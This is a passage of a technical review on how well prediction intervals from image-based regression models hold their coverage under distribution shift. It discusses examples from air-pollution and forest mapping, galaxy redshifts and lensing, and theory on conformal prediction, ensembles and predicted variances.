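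Coverage in one region can be far below the average. Adjei and colleagues estimated fine-particle pollution at 404 monitoring stations in 29 African countries, using satellite and weather measurements given to the model as a table of numbers rather than as images. In cross-validation, they held out whole stations but spread each region's stations across all the folds, so every region also appeared in training. The 90% intervals covered 83.7% of the measurements overall, and 90% to 91% in northern, western and southern Africa. Coverage was 82.1% in central Africa and only 65.3% in East Africa, even though East Africa had 97 stations.

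These figures need some caution because the method Adjei and colleagues describe gives every interval from one trained model the same length, yet they report average lengths from 38 µg/m³ in northern Africa to 73 µg/m³ in East Africa. If the regional pattern is right, having some training stations in a region does not ensure good interval coverage there.

The results for forests and biodiversity look better, but most come from easier tests. Yadav, Nascetti and Ban (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for EO Regression Tasks*, report well-calibrated intervals for building height, tree height and biomass. They trained and tested the tree height and biomass models in Finland. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026) reports good calibration for both low and high predicted tree heights. *Deep Evidential Regression for Sparse Forest Height Estimation from Multimodal Satellite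 Imagery* (2026) reports intervals that are slightly overconfident below the 70% level and slightly conservative above it. Results like these are informative about a new forest region only to the extent that the test forests differ from the training forests.

The true values for forest maps, like those for wealth maps, are partly estimates. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) counts measurement error in the reference data as one component of a biomass map's total uncertainty. The Finnish biomass values that Yadav and colleagues use come from equations that convert laser measurements of trees into tonnes. If another country's foresters use different equations, the same stand of trees could have a different "true" biomass. The precision of reference data also varies between countries, and the building heights that Yadav and colleagues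 use are accurate to 7 cm in Estonia but only to 1 m in Germany.

Prediction intervals can vary sensibly in length and still be too short. In *Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026), which maps underground fungi, raw 90% intervals covered 85.4% of held-out samples. Their average length rose from 61 species in the quarter of samples with the lowest predicted richness to 202 in the quarter with the highest, and coverage was between 84% and 87% in every quarter. A single conformal adjustment might raise coverage most of the way to 90% for similar samples, but it would not account for larger errors on another continent.

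*Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026) held out whole states from a network of ground monitors. All four interval methods it compared, including two designed for spatial data, fell short of 90% coverage. It then randomly split the monitors in each held-out region, used one half to estimate the size of the errors relative to those in the calibration data, and measured coverage on the other half. Across 19 regions, the estimated relative error size had a rank correlation of −0.90 with actual coverage. In the two thirds of regions with the smallest relative errors, coverage predicted from these estimates was within one percentage point of actual coverage on average. Each region had at least 16 monitors, so a mapmaker may need only a modest number of local measurements to estimate the shortfall in coverage.

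## What happens when astronomical models meet fainter galaxies or real telescope images?

Unlike mapmakers, who can send someone to measure a few places in a new region, astronomers often can't get true values for the galaxies they most want to measure, because those galaxies are too faint for the instruments required. The 2023 benchmark includes no astronomical images, so the evidence comes from astronomers' own tests of two regression tasks.

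The first task is estimating redshift. The expansion of the universe stretches light on its way to Earth, and the stretch is greater for more distant galaxies. If light arrives with $1+z$ times its original wavelength, the galaxy's redshift is $z$. A spectrograph, which spreads light into many narrow wavelength ranges, measures redshift almost exactly but needs long exposures. The European space telescope Euclid will cover 1.5 billion galaxies (Roster, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Euclid*), far too many for spectrographs. Astronomers therefore estimate most redshifts from images taken through a handful of colour filters.

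Some redshift models take images as input. Others take a catalogue, which is a table of brightness, colours and sizes that software has measured from the images. Catalogue models aren't strictly image-based regression, but they face the same selection problem, and astronomers have tested their calibration more thoroughly.

The second task concerns strong gravitational lenses. A massive galaxy can bend the light of a galaxy behind it into arcs or a ring. The Einstein radius, roughly the angular radius of that ring, depends on the foreground galaxy's mass. In *Domain Adaptation for Measurements of Strong Gravitational Lenses*, Swierc, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2023) estimate that about a thousand lenses are known and that new surveys will find more than 100,000. A thousand is too few to train a network, so researchers train on simulated lenses, which can differ from real images in noise,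 blurring and galaxy shapes.

### Which galaxies have spectra

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, where a larger number means a fainter object and a difference of five means a factor of 100 in brightness. *DEmP2026* (Hsieh, 2026) used images from Hyper Suprime-Cam, a camera on the Subaru telescope. In the camera's wide survey, half of the objects with secure spectroscopic redshifts are brighter than magnitude 21.3, but the images show objects down to about magnitude 26.2, almost 100 times fainter.

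If astronomers chose targets for spectroscopy only by their brightness and colours, and the model used the same quantities, the result would be covariate shift. But the spectrograph's success can also depend on redshift. Suppose galaxies at redshifts 0.3 and 2.5 have identical colours and are equally common, and the spectrograph gets a secure redshift for 90% of the near ones and 30% of the far ones. Then 75% of the training galaxies with these colours would be near, when the true figure is 50%. Weighting galaxies by colour can't correct this, because the near and far galaxies would get the same weight.

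Where some kinds of galaxy have no spectra at all, there is also support mismatch. *Diagnosing the Effects of Spectroscopic Training Set Imperfection on Photometric Redshift Performance* (2026) imitated the target selection of several real surveys. One selection produced a training set that the paper calls catastrophically poor. The most representative set included nearly every combination of redshift and magnitude in the test set, even though another set was denser. The number of spectra alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will transfer.

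### The probability integral transform

Redshift models usually return a whole probability distribution $p(z \mid x)$, because the same colours may fit two very different redshifts. To check these distributions, astronomers calculate the probability integral transform (PIT) for each galaxy with a known redshift $z_i$:

$$u_i = \int_0^{z_i} p(z \mid x_i)\,dz$$

The value $u_i$ is the share of the predicted probability that lies below the true redshift. If the prediction is a bell curve centred on 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true redshift is 0.55, then $u_i$ is 0.84.

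For calibrated predictions, the histogram of $u$ is flat between 0 and 1. If the predicted distributions are too narrow, too many true redshifts fall in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a systematic error in one direction makes the histogram lopsided. The central 90% interval contains the true redshift exactly when $u$ is between 0.05 and 0.95, so a flat histogram means correct coverage at every level.

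That coverage is still an average over one sample of galaxies, and it can guarantee little about another sample. In Hsieh's data, for example, only 6.2% of the galaxies brighter than magnitude 22 have redshifts above 1, compared with 45.5% of the fainter ones. A model that ignored colours and returned the bright sample's redshift distribution for every galaxy would have a perfectly flat PIT histogram on the bright galaxies. But its interval from 0 to 1 would contain the redshifts of 93.8% of the bright galaxies and only 54.5% of the faint ones.

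Real models do use colours, but a flat histogram doesn't show how well they use them. Dey and Speagle (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Dramatically Outperform Bespoke Photometric Redshift Estimators*, therefore prefer a score that also rewards narrow distributions around the true redshift.

### Tests with catalogue colours

Chen, Rocher and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Photo-z Estimates*, tried to apply a calibration from one part of the sky to another. Their true redshifts come from DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument. They trained a normalising flow on about 1.1 million objects in one patch of sky, kept 121,594 from the same patch for validation, and tested on 2.0 million in a separate patch. A normalising flow turns random draws from a bell curve into possible redshifts through a series of reversible steps that depend on the galaxy's measurements.

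The histograms were not flat, and their shape changed with redshift. Stretching or narrowing all the distributions by one common factor didn't fix this. Chen and colleagues then fitted a separate correction in each of six redshift ranges, using the validation objects. For example, if 8% of the validation objects in a range had $u$ below 0.05, the redshift at the model's 5% quantile became the 8% quantile.

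This correction makes the validation histogram almost flat by construction, but it improved the histogram for the new patch of sky only modestly. The two patches are very alike, since DESI chose its targets by the same rules in both, and the colours and redshifts have similar distributions. With two million test objects, even a slight miscalibration is visible in a histogram, so the remaining error may matter little in practice. Chen and colleagues warn that the correction may not hold for galaxies with other colours or redshifts.

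Hsieh tested a much larger change by training networks only on galaxies brighter than magnitude 22 and applying them to fainter ones. The networks take random numbers as an extra input, so repeated runs produce a sample of possible redshifts. The table gives percent coverage on the fainter galaxies before recalibration.

| True redshift | Bright training galaxies | Faint test galaxies | Coverage of 68% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
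|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 126,382 | 68,700 | 67.8 | 89.6 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 5,325 | 45,267 | 66.4 | 90.6 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1,527 | 6,864 | 54.2 | 77.8 |
| Above 2 | 1,571 | 5,315 | 12.4 | 19.9 |
| All | 134,805 | 126,146 | 64.2 | 86.4 |

Overall coverage falls only moderately, because just 4% of the test galaxies have redshifts above 2. For those galaxies the intervals nearly always miss.

Grouping galaxies by their true redshift exaggerates this failure somewhat. Even a calibrated model's intervals miss more often for galaxies with unusually high redshifts for their colours, and many of these galaxies fall in the top group. In Hsieh's main test, which used a random split and had correct overall coverage, 68% intervals covered only 35% to 55% of the galaxies above redshift 3. But 12% coverage is far lower than that, and four fifths of the galaxies above redshift 2 had errors larger than $0.15(1+z)$.

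A lack of training examples doesn't fully explain the failure either, since the network had about as many between redshifts 1.5 and 2, where coverage was 54%, as it had beyond redshift 2. A more likely reason is that beyond redshift 2, the objects bright enough to be in the training set are mostly quasars, whose light comes from gas around a black hole, while the faint test objects are mostly ordinary galaxies.

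Hsieh considers the experiment an extreme case, because real training sets contain some faint galaxies. In another respect the test is too easy, because every faint test galaxy has a secure spectroscopic redshift, which excludes galaxies whose redshifts the spectrograph could not measure securely.

In a second experiment, Hsieh trained the model on blue galaxies and tested it on red ones. The 68% intervals covered 63% of the red galaxies, and the 95% intervals covered 91%. Hsieh's full method also widens the distributions of galaxies that lie far from the training set. This correction made the 68% intervals too wide in both experiments, so they covered 73% of the faint galaxies and 75% of the red ones. Hsieh had fitted the correction on the few training galaxies that were unlike the rest, which were mostly odd objects with poor estimates. The test galaxies, however, were ordinary ones that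 were unfamiliar because the cut had removed galaxies like them from the training set.

The choice of model also matters. Dey and Speagle trained six models on 35,011 simulated galaxies that imitated a real spectroscopic selection, then tested them on a representative sample. Three were tabular foundation models, which are general-purpose networks already trained on huge numbers of artificial tables. They scored between −15.3 and −15.0, where lower is better, while three specialised redshift methods scored between −12.1 and −6.7. The score combines accuracy and calibration, so it doesn't show how often any of the six models' intervals would contain the true redshift.

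### One galaxy's interval and a population's redshifts

Many astronomers need only the mean redshift of a group of galaxies, not the redshift of each one. Euclid will measure how matter along the line of sight slightly distorts the shapes of distant galaxies. For this, researchers sort the galaxies into redshift bins and need each bin's mean redshift to within $0.002(1+z)$, or 0.003 at a redshift of 0.5.

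Poor interval coverage doesn't imply an error in the population mean, or vice versa. Suppose redshift errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $0.02(1+z)$. If the errors are centred on zero but every 90% interval is half as long as it should be, coverage drops to 59%, but the mean redshift of a large bin is still right. If the lengths are correct but every prediction is $0.004(1+z)$ too high, coverage drops only from 90% to 89%, while the error in the mean is twice Euclid's limit.

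Hsieh's faint galaxies are a real example of the second problem. Their 68% intervals contained the true redshift for 64% of the galaxies, which is nearly right. But adding up their predicted distributions gives a mean redshift of 0.943, while the true mean is 1.005. This error of 0.062 is about 15 times Euclid's limit at that redshift.

A flatter PIT histogram also doesn't always improve the estimated population mean. After Chen and colleagues applied their correction, the error in the mean was 0.0016 to 0.0019 in the four bins between redshifts 0.2 and 1.0, which meets Euclid's requirement. Between 1.0 and 1.6, the error rose from 0.021 before the correction to 0.026 after it, although variation between training runs could explain the increase. They caution that Euclid's galaxies differ from those DESI selects, so success on DESI objects doesn't show that the method is accurate enough for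 Euclid.

Roster and colleagues address the population problem using simulated catalogues. They assign every galaxy to the cell it most resembles in a self-organising map, a grid whose cells each represent a typical set of colours. Assuming covariate shift, they then reweight the galaxies that have spectra to match the survey. If a cell holds 2% of the survey's galaxies but only 1% of those with spectra, each spectrum in that cell counts double.

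Roster and colleagues remove survey galaxies from cells that have no spectra. This makes the estimated mean more reliable, but it then describes only the galaxies that remain. None of the ten redshift bins met Euclid's requirement when they binned whole cells by mean spectroscopic redshift, but eight did when they binned individual galaxies by estimated redshift. With spectra selected more like those of a real survey, at most six did. The researchers call their set-up idealised, so these counts are not forecasts of Euclid's first results. The counts also concern only population means, and an individual galaxy's interval could still be badly wrong.

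### Redshifts from images

An image-based model can pick up differences in noise and sharpness that a catalogue partly removes. In *The Domain Adaptation Problem in photometric redshift estimation*, Treyer, Ait-Ouahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a network on real images of about 155,000 galaxies in COSMOS, a very deeply observed field. Each galaxy has six images of 64 × 64 pixels, one per filter. The network returns a probability for each of 360 redshift ranges. For most of the faint galaxies, the "true" redshifts are estimates from measurements in 30 filters.

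Telescopes had observed the same field, COSMOS, through two slightly different ultraviolet filters, which allowed a clean test of acquisition shift. The network was equally accurate with either filter when the training and test images came from the same one. When Treyer and colleagues trained it on images from one filter and applied it to images from the other, its errors grew significantly.

Other fields differ from COSMOS in noise, sharpness and the amount of foreground dust from our own galaxy. In the DEEP2 field, the network predicted an implausible distribution of redshifts for faint galaxies. Adding DEEP2's own spectroscopic galaxies to the training set reduced the errors on held-out galaxies of the same kind, but it made the predictions for the field's 714,000 galaxies as a whole even less plausible. The network now placed all of them within the redshift range of the few that had spectra.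 A user who checked only the galaxies with spectra would have believed that the problem was solved. Treyer and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise which field an image came from, much as pathology models can recognise a hospital.

They had more success with domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled images from one setting and unlabelled images from another. In their adversarial version, a second network is trained to identify whether an image comes from COSMOS or the new field, using the first network's internal features. The first network is trained to predict redshifts while making that distinction as hard as possible. With 100,000 unlabelled DEEP2 images, the predicted distribution for faint galaxies came much closer to that of COSMOS.

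This check assumes that the two fields have similar redshift distributions. A more independent check used about 1,600 DEEP2 galaxies that a narrow filter had selected as probably near redshift 1.47. Adaptation made large errors on these galaxies much rarer.

The effect on the intervals is less clear. Among galaxies between magnitudes 24 and 25, the share with a 68% interval wider than 1.5 in redshift fell from 11–23%, depending on the field, to 7–10%. Treyer and colleagues treat the width as a measure of reliability but didn't measure coverage, so the narrower intervals could reflect better predictions or new overconfidence.

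*Extracting redshifts from 2D slitless spectroscopic images using deep learning* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated images for a Chinese space telescope, in which each galaxy's light is spread into a blurred spectrum. The test set deliberately differs from the training set, with the redshift distribution expected from the survey. A ResNet34 with a Gaussian output and Monte Carlo dropout had a typical error of $0.010(1+z)$ and an average stated standard deviation of $0.016(1+z)$. These figures show no sign of severe overconfidence, but an average can hide many intervals that are too short, so it can't replace a measurement of coverage.

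### From simulated lenses to noisy ones

For lenses, researchers have combined domain adaptation with uncertainty estimates and checked coverage before and after. They mostly use a method called maximum mean discrepancy. It compares the feature vectors $s$ of the labelled training images with the feature vectors $t$ of the unlabelled new ones:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)]$$

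Here $s'$ and $t'$ are other images from the same two groups, and $k$ is a similarity score that is high for nearby vectors. The result is zero if both groups of vectors have the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions become more different. Developers add it to the ordinary prediction loss so that training favours features with similar distributions in both groups.

In 2023, Swierc and colleagues used this method to predict Einstein radii, but they did not produce prediction intervals. They trained on simulated images of lenses without noise and tested on simulated images with the noise and blurring of the Dark Energy Survey, a real sky survey. With the method, the share of variance explained on the noisy images rose from 50% to 95%.

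Swierc, Tamargo-Arizmendi and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Adaptive Neural Posterior Estimation for Strong Gravitational Lens Analysis*, extended the approach to full probability distributions for five lens properties, using 200,000 training images from each group. On noisy images, typical errors in the Einstein radius ran from −0.38 to +0.13 arcseconds without adaptation and from −0.045 to +0.039 with it. The change was even larger for one measure of the lens's elongation, where the typical error fell from 0.75 to about 0.07. The true values of that measure never exceeded 0.2 in size, so the unadapted network's estimates were typically far outside the possible range. Its distributions on noisy images were also highly overconfident, while the adapted network's were well calibrated.

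Agarwal, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *Neural network prediction of strong lensing systems with domain adaptation*, ran a similar experiment with a Gaussian model and 100,000 images per group. The table gives the network's average error in the Einstein radius and its average predicted standard deviation, both in thousandths of an arcsecond. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

| Training | Error, clean images | Stated, clean images | Error, noisy images | Stated, noisy images |
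|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | 16.4 | 20.3 | 58.5 | 20.5 |
| With adaptation | 38.9 | 62.8 | 46.1 | 62.8 |

Without adaptation, the predicted uncertainty is the same for clean and noisy images, although the error is more than three times as large on the noisy ones. Adaptation reduces the error on noisy images by only a fifth but triples the predicted uncertainty. Calibration therefore improves mostly because the intervals become wider, and they become wider for clean images too.

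A likely reason is that the network learns to estimate uncertainty only from the clean images, since only those have labels. Adaptation makes it less accurate on those images, so it learns to predict larger uncertainties for all images. Adaptation worked better in the run that Agarwal and colleagues feature, where it halved the error on noisy images and reduced the network's overconfidence from significant to slight.

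In all three experiments the "real" images are also simulations, and the lenses have the same range of properties in both groups. Swierc and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that if noise were the only difference, developers could just add noise to the training images. They expect adaptation to work poorly if real lenses have a different distribution of Einstein radii, which would be label shift. Forcing the features of the two groups to match could then make small lenses look like large ones.

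Tests closer to real use are small or hard to interpret. *Lens Modeling of STRIDES Strongly Lensed Quasars using Neural Posterior Estimation* (2024) tests a network on 20 simulated lenses with deliberately shifted properties, then applies it to real Hubble images. With only 20 lenses, the standard error for a coverage of 90% would be about 7 percentage points. *Lens Model Accuracy in the Expected LSST Lensed AGN Sample* (2025) compares results on a shifted test set with results on lenses drawn from the training distribution, to check whether the shift causes bias. But the shifted set contains only detectable, informative lenses, while the other is a random selection that includes harder ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of the shift with that of lens difficulty. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Inferring Weak Lensing Shear* (2026), which measures the slight distortion of galaxy shapes,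 reports good calibration despite overlapping galaxies and camera faults, but only for test images from the training distribution.

Researchers can't measure coverage directly on real lenses, because nobody knows the true Einstein radius independently of some model. *Probabilistic redshift estimation of undetected galaxies from multi-band background light maps* (Li, Hildebrandt and Van Waerbeke, 2026) proposes a partial substitute for measuring coverage in a related problem, estimating the redshift distribution of galaxies too faint to detect individually. Its network also predicts quantities that astronomers can measure in the same observations. If those predictions disagree with the measurements, the simulations probably don't match the sky, and astronomers should trust the redshift estimates less.

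## Why do the intervals stay too narrow when the images change?

In every field, developers set the lengths of prediction intervals using errors on the original kind of images. Coverage on new images falls if the errors grow while the intervals stay the same length, and it falls further if the network gives unfamiliar images shorter intervals.

### Where the conformal proof fails

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the proof of the conformal guarantee depends on the test case being equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ cases. If errors tend to be larger at a new hospital, the test image is more likely to have one of the largest scores, and coverage falls below $k/(n+1)$.

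Suppose that an error at the new hospital is distributed like the largest of three errors from the old one. With ten validation images from the old hospital, a 90% interval extends as far as the largest validation error. We can then treat the ten validation errors and the test image's three as 13 old errors, and the interval misses if the largest of the 13 is one of the test image's three. This happens with probability 3/13, so coverage is 10/13, or 77%, instead of the 10/11, or 91%, expected at the old hospital. More validation images from the old hospital would not help. With a very large validation set, the interval would cover 90% of old errors, but it would cover a new error with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%.

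In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2022), Barber, Candès and colleagues isolate this effect in real data. They predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states at 3,444 points in time, using only earlier data for each prediction. The 90% intervals from a conformal method covered 85.2% of the true values. When they shuffled the same data into a random order, which makes the cases exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%. The transfers were noisier in the middle of the period than at the start, so intervals based on the quieter early data were too narrow. In another experiment, they used US counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the vote elsewhere in the country, and coverage was only 74%.

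Any kind of shift affects conformal coverage only through the distribution of scores, as Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, point out. With a large validation set,

$$\text{coverage} \approx F_{\text{new}}\big(F_{\text{old}}^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)$$

where $F_{\text{old}}(s)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(s)$ are the shares of old and new images with a score of at most $s$. For intervals of fixed length, the score is the absolute error. How the images themselves have changed matters only if it changes the errors.

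### Bias against spread

Errors can grow by shifting in one direction, which is bias, or by scattering more widely. Suppose that errors on old images follow a bell curve centred on zero. A fixed 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the prediction. The table shows the interval's coverage, in percent, when the errors change. Bias here means that the true values are higher than predicted on average.

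| Errors on new images | Coverage | True value above the interval | True value below the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 90.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Bias of half a standard deviation | 85.8 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| Bias of one standard deviation | 73.6 | 26.0 | 0.4 |
| Bias of two standard deviations | 36.1 | 63.9 | 0.0 |
| Spread 1.25 times as large | 81.2 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Spread 1.5 times as large | 72.7 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
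| Spread twice as large | 58.9 | 20.5 | 20.5 |

A small bias lowers coverage only a little because fewer misses on one side of the interval partly offset the extra misses on the other. Once the bias reaches one standard deviation, the misses on the first side are already close to zero and can't fall much further, so coverage drops quickly.

Bias and spread can cause the same loss of coverage but need different remedies. A bias of one standard deviation and a spread 1.5 times as large both lower coverage to about 73%. If developers knew the bias, they could add it to every prediction and restore 90% coverage without lengthening the intervals. If they widened the intervals instead, they would have to make them about 39% longer. For the larger spread, they would have to make the intervals 50% longer or find a more accurate model.

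Some of the changes described earlier should mainly produce bias, such as a scanner that adds two years to every brain-age estimate or annotators who draw every nucleus slightly larger. Others, such as blurrier images, might mainly increase the spread of the errors. Knowing whether the true values fall mostly above or mostly below the intervals would help to distinguish the two, but checking this requires true values from the new setting.

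### A bound on the lost coverage

How much coverage can a shift cost if the errors don't follow a bell curve? Barber and colleagues answer this with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Their bound for split conformal prediction is

$$\text{coverage} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\text{TV}}\big(R, R^{(i)}\big)$$

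Here $R$ is the list of all $n+1$ errors, including the unknown test error, and $R^{(i)}$ is the same list after swapping the test case with validation case $i$. If the cases are exchangeable, the swap does not change the distribution of the list, so every distance is zero and the bound reduces to the ordinary guarantee. The bound holds for any distribution of the data.

If the cases are independent and $d$ is the distance between the old and new error distributions, each term in the sum is at most $2d - d^2$. Correia and Louizos give a shorter argument that removes the factor of two. Once the interval length is fixed, a miss is an event whose probability can differ by at most $d$ between the two distributions. The table applies both bounds to the bell-curve example.

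| Change in the errors | Distance $d$ | Coverage guaranteed with $2d-d^2$ | Coverage guaranteed with $d$ | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of one standard deviation | 0.21 | 53% | 69% | 74% |
| Spread twice as large | 0.32 | 36% | 58% | 59% |

The bound means that a small change in the errors can lower coverage only slightly. This helps explain why conformal methods often work tolerably well on real data that are not quite exchangeable.

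The bound is much less helpful to a user with a particular set of new images. The distance between the error distributions depends on the new errors, which nobody knows without true values, and a user with enough true values to estimate that distance could measure coverage directly. The bound also doesn't show whether coverage will be too low or too high. Barber and colleagues note that errors can become less variable as well as more variable, and a user would need further assumptions to know which to expect. For instance, intervals calibrated on difficult lesions covered too many of the easier moles.

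The loss of coverage is also measured in percentage points, so it matters most when the target coverage is high. A distance of 0.05 allows the miss rate to rise from 10% to 15% for 90% intervals, and from 1% to 6% for 99% intervals.

Newer bounds replace total variation with distances that are easier to estimate, but they need other information. Correia and Louizos use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their basic bound limits the average loss of coverage across all target levels and needs labelled test cases. Another version needs no labels, but it was designed for classification, where a model can calculate the score of every possible answer. This is harder in regression because the possible answers form a continuous range.

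*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how much coverage a classifier can lose. The limit is the product of three quantities: how far the images in each class have shifted, how much the score can change in response, and how densely the scores were packed before the shift. In the experiments, prediction sets with an 80% target, calibrated on ordinary small photographs, covered 76% of images after a mild change in appearance and noise, and 30% after a severe one.

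Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive intervals that keep their coverage under any shift up to a chosen size (*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*). But a developer must know in advance how large the shift could be, and can't learn this from the old images.

### Shifts that cost nothing

Because the bound depends on errors, a large change in the images can be harmless. Suppose a new microscope adds a coloured border to every image. The border distinguishes every new image from the old ones, so the distance between the two sets of images is 1, the maximum. But if the network ignores the border, its predictions and errors stay the same, and coverage remains 90%.

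Barber and colleagues make the same point about changes in features that a model doesn't use. They also give a linear regression example in which the inputs drift over time but their relation to the output stays the same. In this example, the distance between the lists of errors shrinks towards zero as the data grow, even though the inputs are far from exchangeable.

A visible difference between two sets of images is weak evidence about coverage. Howard and colleagues could tell almost perfectly which hospital a tissue slide came from, but intervals will fail at another hospital only if the differences between hospitals affect the errors. A change in the annotators' rules can also create large errors without any change in the images.

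### Why a predicted variance can be wrong too

Methods whose intervals vary by image could avoid the problem in principle. If a new hospital's images double a network's errors and the network also doubles its predicted standard deviation, coverage stays at 90%. For bell-shaped errors centred on zero, only the ratio matters:

$$\text{coverage} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(1.645\,\frac{s}{e}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve, $e$ is the factor by which the errors grow and $s$ is the factor by which the predicted standard deviation grows. If the errors double and the predicted standard deviation stays the same, coverage is 59%, as with a fixed interval. If the errors double and the predicted standard deviation halves, coverage is only 32%, so an interval that adapts in the wrong direction is worse than one that can't adapt at all.

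The network predicts the variance as well as the value, so the variance can be wrong too. In the Gaussian model of Gustafsson and colleagues, two small layers calculate the variance from the same kind of 512-number feature vector as the predicted value. Training fits these layers to the squared errors on the training images. The loss function doesn't determine the variance for feature vectors unlike those from training, so on unfamiliar images the network has to extrapolate both the variance and the value. It has learned which training images are hard to predict, but this doesn't necessarily make it predict a higher variance for new kinds of images. The outer quantiles in quantile regression have the same weakness.

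Predicted variance can be a very poor signal that an image is unfamiliar, as the synthetic cell images show. Gustafsson and colleagues set a cut-off at the predicted variance that 95% of validation images stay below. About half of the test images in Cells-Gap have counts that never occurred in training, yet 97.5% of the test images stayed below the cut-off. One plausible reason is that the network interpolates a low variance across the gap from the familiar counts on either side. Predicted variance worked better on Cells-Tails, where 31% of the test images exceeded the cut-off, but coverage was still only 54%.

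When only the annotators' rules change, even a perfect reaction to unfamiliar images would not help, because the images look the same as before.

### When ensemble members agree on a mistake

Ensembles are supposed to detect unfamiliar images through disagreement between their members. But the members learn from the same images, labels and missing cases, and differ mainly in the random choices made during training. One can split the error of member $m$ into a part $b$ that all members share and a part $d_m$ of its own:

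$$\mu_m - y = b + d_m$$

The variance of the predictions depends only on the $d_m$, because adding the same $b$ to every prediction shifts their average but not their spread. Suppose a microscope misses faint cells, and five networks predict 78, 80, 80, 81 and 81 cells for an image that contains 100. Their variance is 1.2, which gives an unadjusted 90% interval from about 78 to 82, even though every prediction is about 20 cells too low.

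*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* notes that ensemble members may diverge or continue in the same direction when they extrapolate beyond their training data, so their disagreement is a sign of unfamiliar data only if they happen to extrapolate differently. The error that members share could also explain why the benchmark's ensembles gave wider intervals where errors were larger, but still not wide enough.

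Tuning a model's settings on the old data doesn't reliably help either. The same benchmark measured how much tuning improved the Winkler score, which combines coverage and interval length, on held-out data from the training distribution and on the test data. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.40 under a mild shift and 0.04 under a severe one. A model's settings partly determine how it behaves far from the old data, but we can't tell from the old data which settings will work well there.

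### The stained-tissue anomaly

The stained-tissue dataset is the benchmark's clearest sign that adaptive intervals can shrink when they should grow. The Gaussian model's intervals were longer than the fixed-length ones on validation images, but on tissue from the other hospital they covered only 59% of the true values, while the fixed-length intervals covered 84%.

The most likely explanation is that the Gaussian intervals became much shorter on the new tissue. Gustafsson and colleagues report no interval lengths for test images, so this is an inference, but their results for the variance cut-off support it. The table gives the share of test images whose predicted variance exceeded the level that 5% of validation images exceed, and compares the Gaussian model's coverage with that of the fixed-length intervals.

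| Dataset | Test images above the variance cut-off | Gaussian coverage minus fixed-length coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | 31% | +13 points |
| Aerial | 29% | +6 points |
| Skin | 22% | +9 points |
| Wealth | 7% | −3 points |
| Brain | 2% | −1 point |
| Tissue | 0.1% | −25 points |

On heart, aerial and skin images, the network predicted high variance far more often than on validation images, and its intervals did better than fixed ones. But on the new tissue, it almost never predicted high variance. The average interval on validation images may have been long partly because a minority of squares had very long intervals, and such squares seem nearly absent from the test set.

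The other methods' results fit this explanation. The three methods that train an output to set the interval's length had the lowest coverage on tissue, while the two that don't, fixed-length conformal prediction and the plain ensemble, both stayed above 80%. Combining several Gaussian networks did not help, and their disagreement did little to reveal the shift. It stayed below the validation cut-off for 95.4% of the test images, very close to the 95% expected without any shift.

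The intervals would have to shrink a lot. If the Gaussian network's errors on the new tissue resemble those of the plain network, intervals of equal length would cover 59% of the true values if they were roughly 500 pixels long, less than half the validation average. The colour of the stain could cause this kind of shrinkage. If darker squares in the training data had larger errors, the network would learn to predict longer intervals for them. It would then predict short intervals for images from a laboratory with a paler stain, however large its actual errors on those images were.

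Another possibility is that the Gaussian network's predictions became much worse than the plain network's. Gustafsson and colleagues do not report the Gaussian network's error on the new tissue, but their code is public, so other researchers could test this by measuring the errors and interval lengths on the test images.

### The gap between validation and test error

In the benchmark, coverage tended to fall more on datasets where errors grew more, with stained tissue as the exception. Gustafsson and colleagues measured the growth in error as the gap between the plain regression networks' mean absolute error on validation and test images, and the loss of coverage as its average distance from 90% across the five methods.

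Much of the general trend is arithmetic, because larger errors usually mean that a fixed interval covers fewer of the true values. In the bell-curve example, a 46% increase in the mean absolute error lowers coverage to about 74%, whether the increase comes from bias or from spread. If the error doubles, coverage falls to 54% when the cause is bias and 59% when it is spread. Mean error is less closely tied to coverage when a few errors are enormous. If 2% of the images had errors of 50 standard deviations and the rest did not change, the mean error would more than double, but coverage would fall by less than two points.

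The exception would make sense if the Gaussian intervals shrank, because coverage depends on how the interval lengths change as well as on how much the errors grow, and the gap measures only the errors. On tissue, the average shortfall across the five methods was 20 points, the largest shortfall for any of the six real datasets, although the plain network's errors grew only moderately. The fixed-length intervals, which can't shrink, fell short by 6 points, about what one would expect from that increase in errors.

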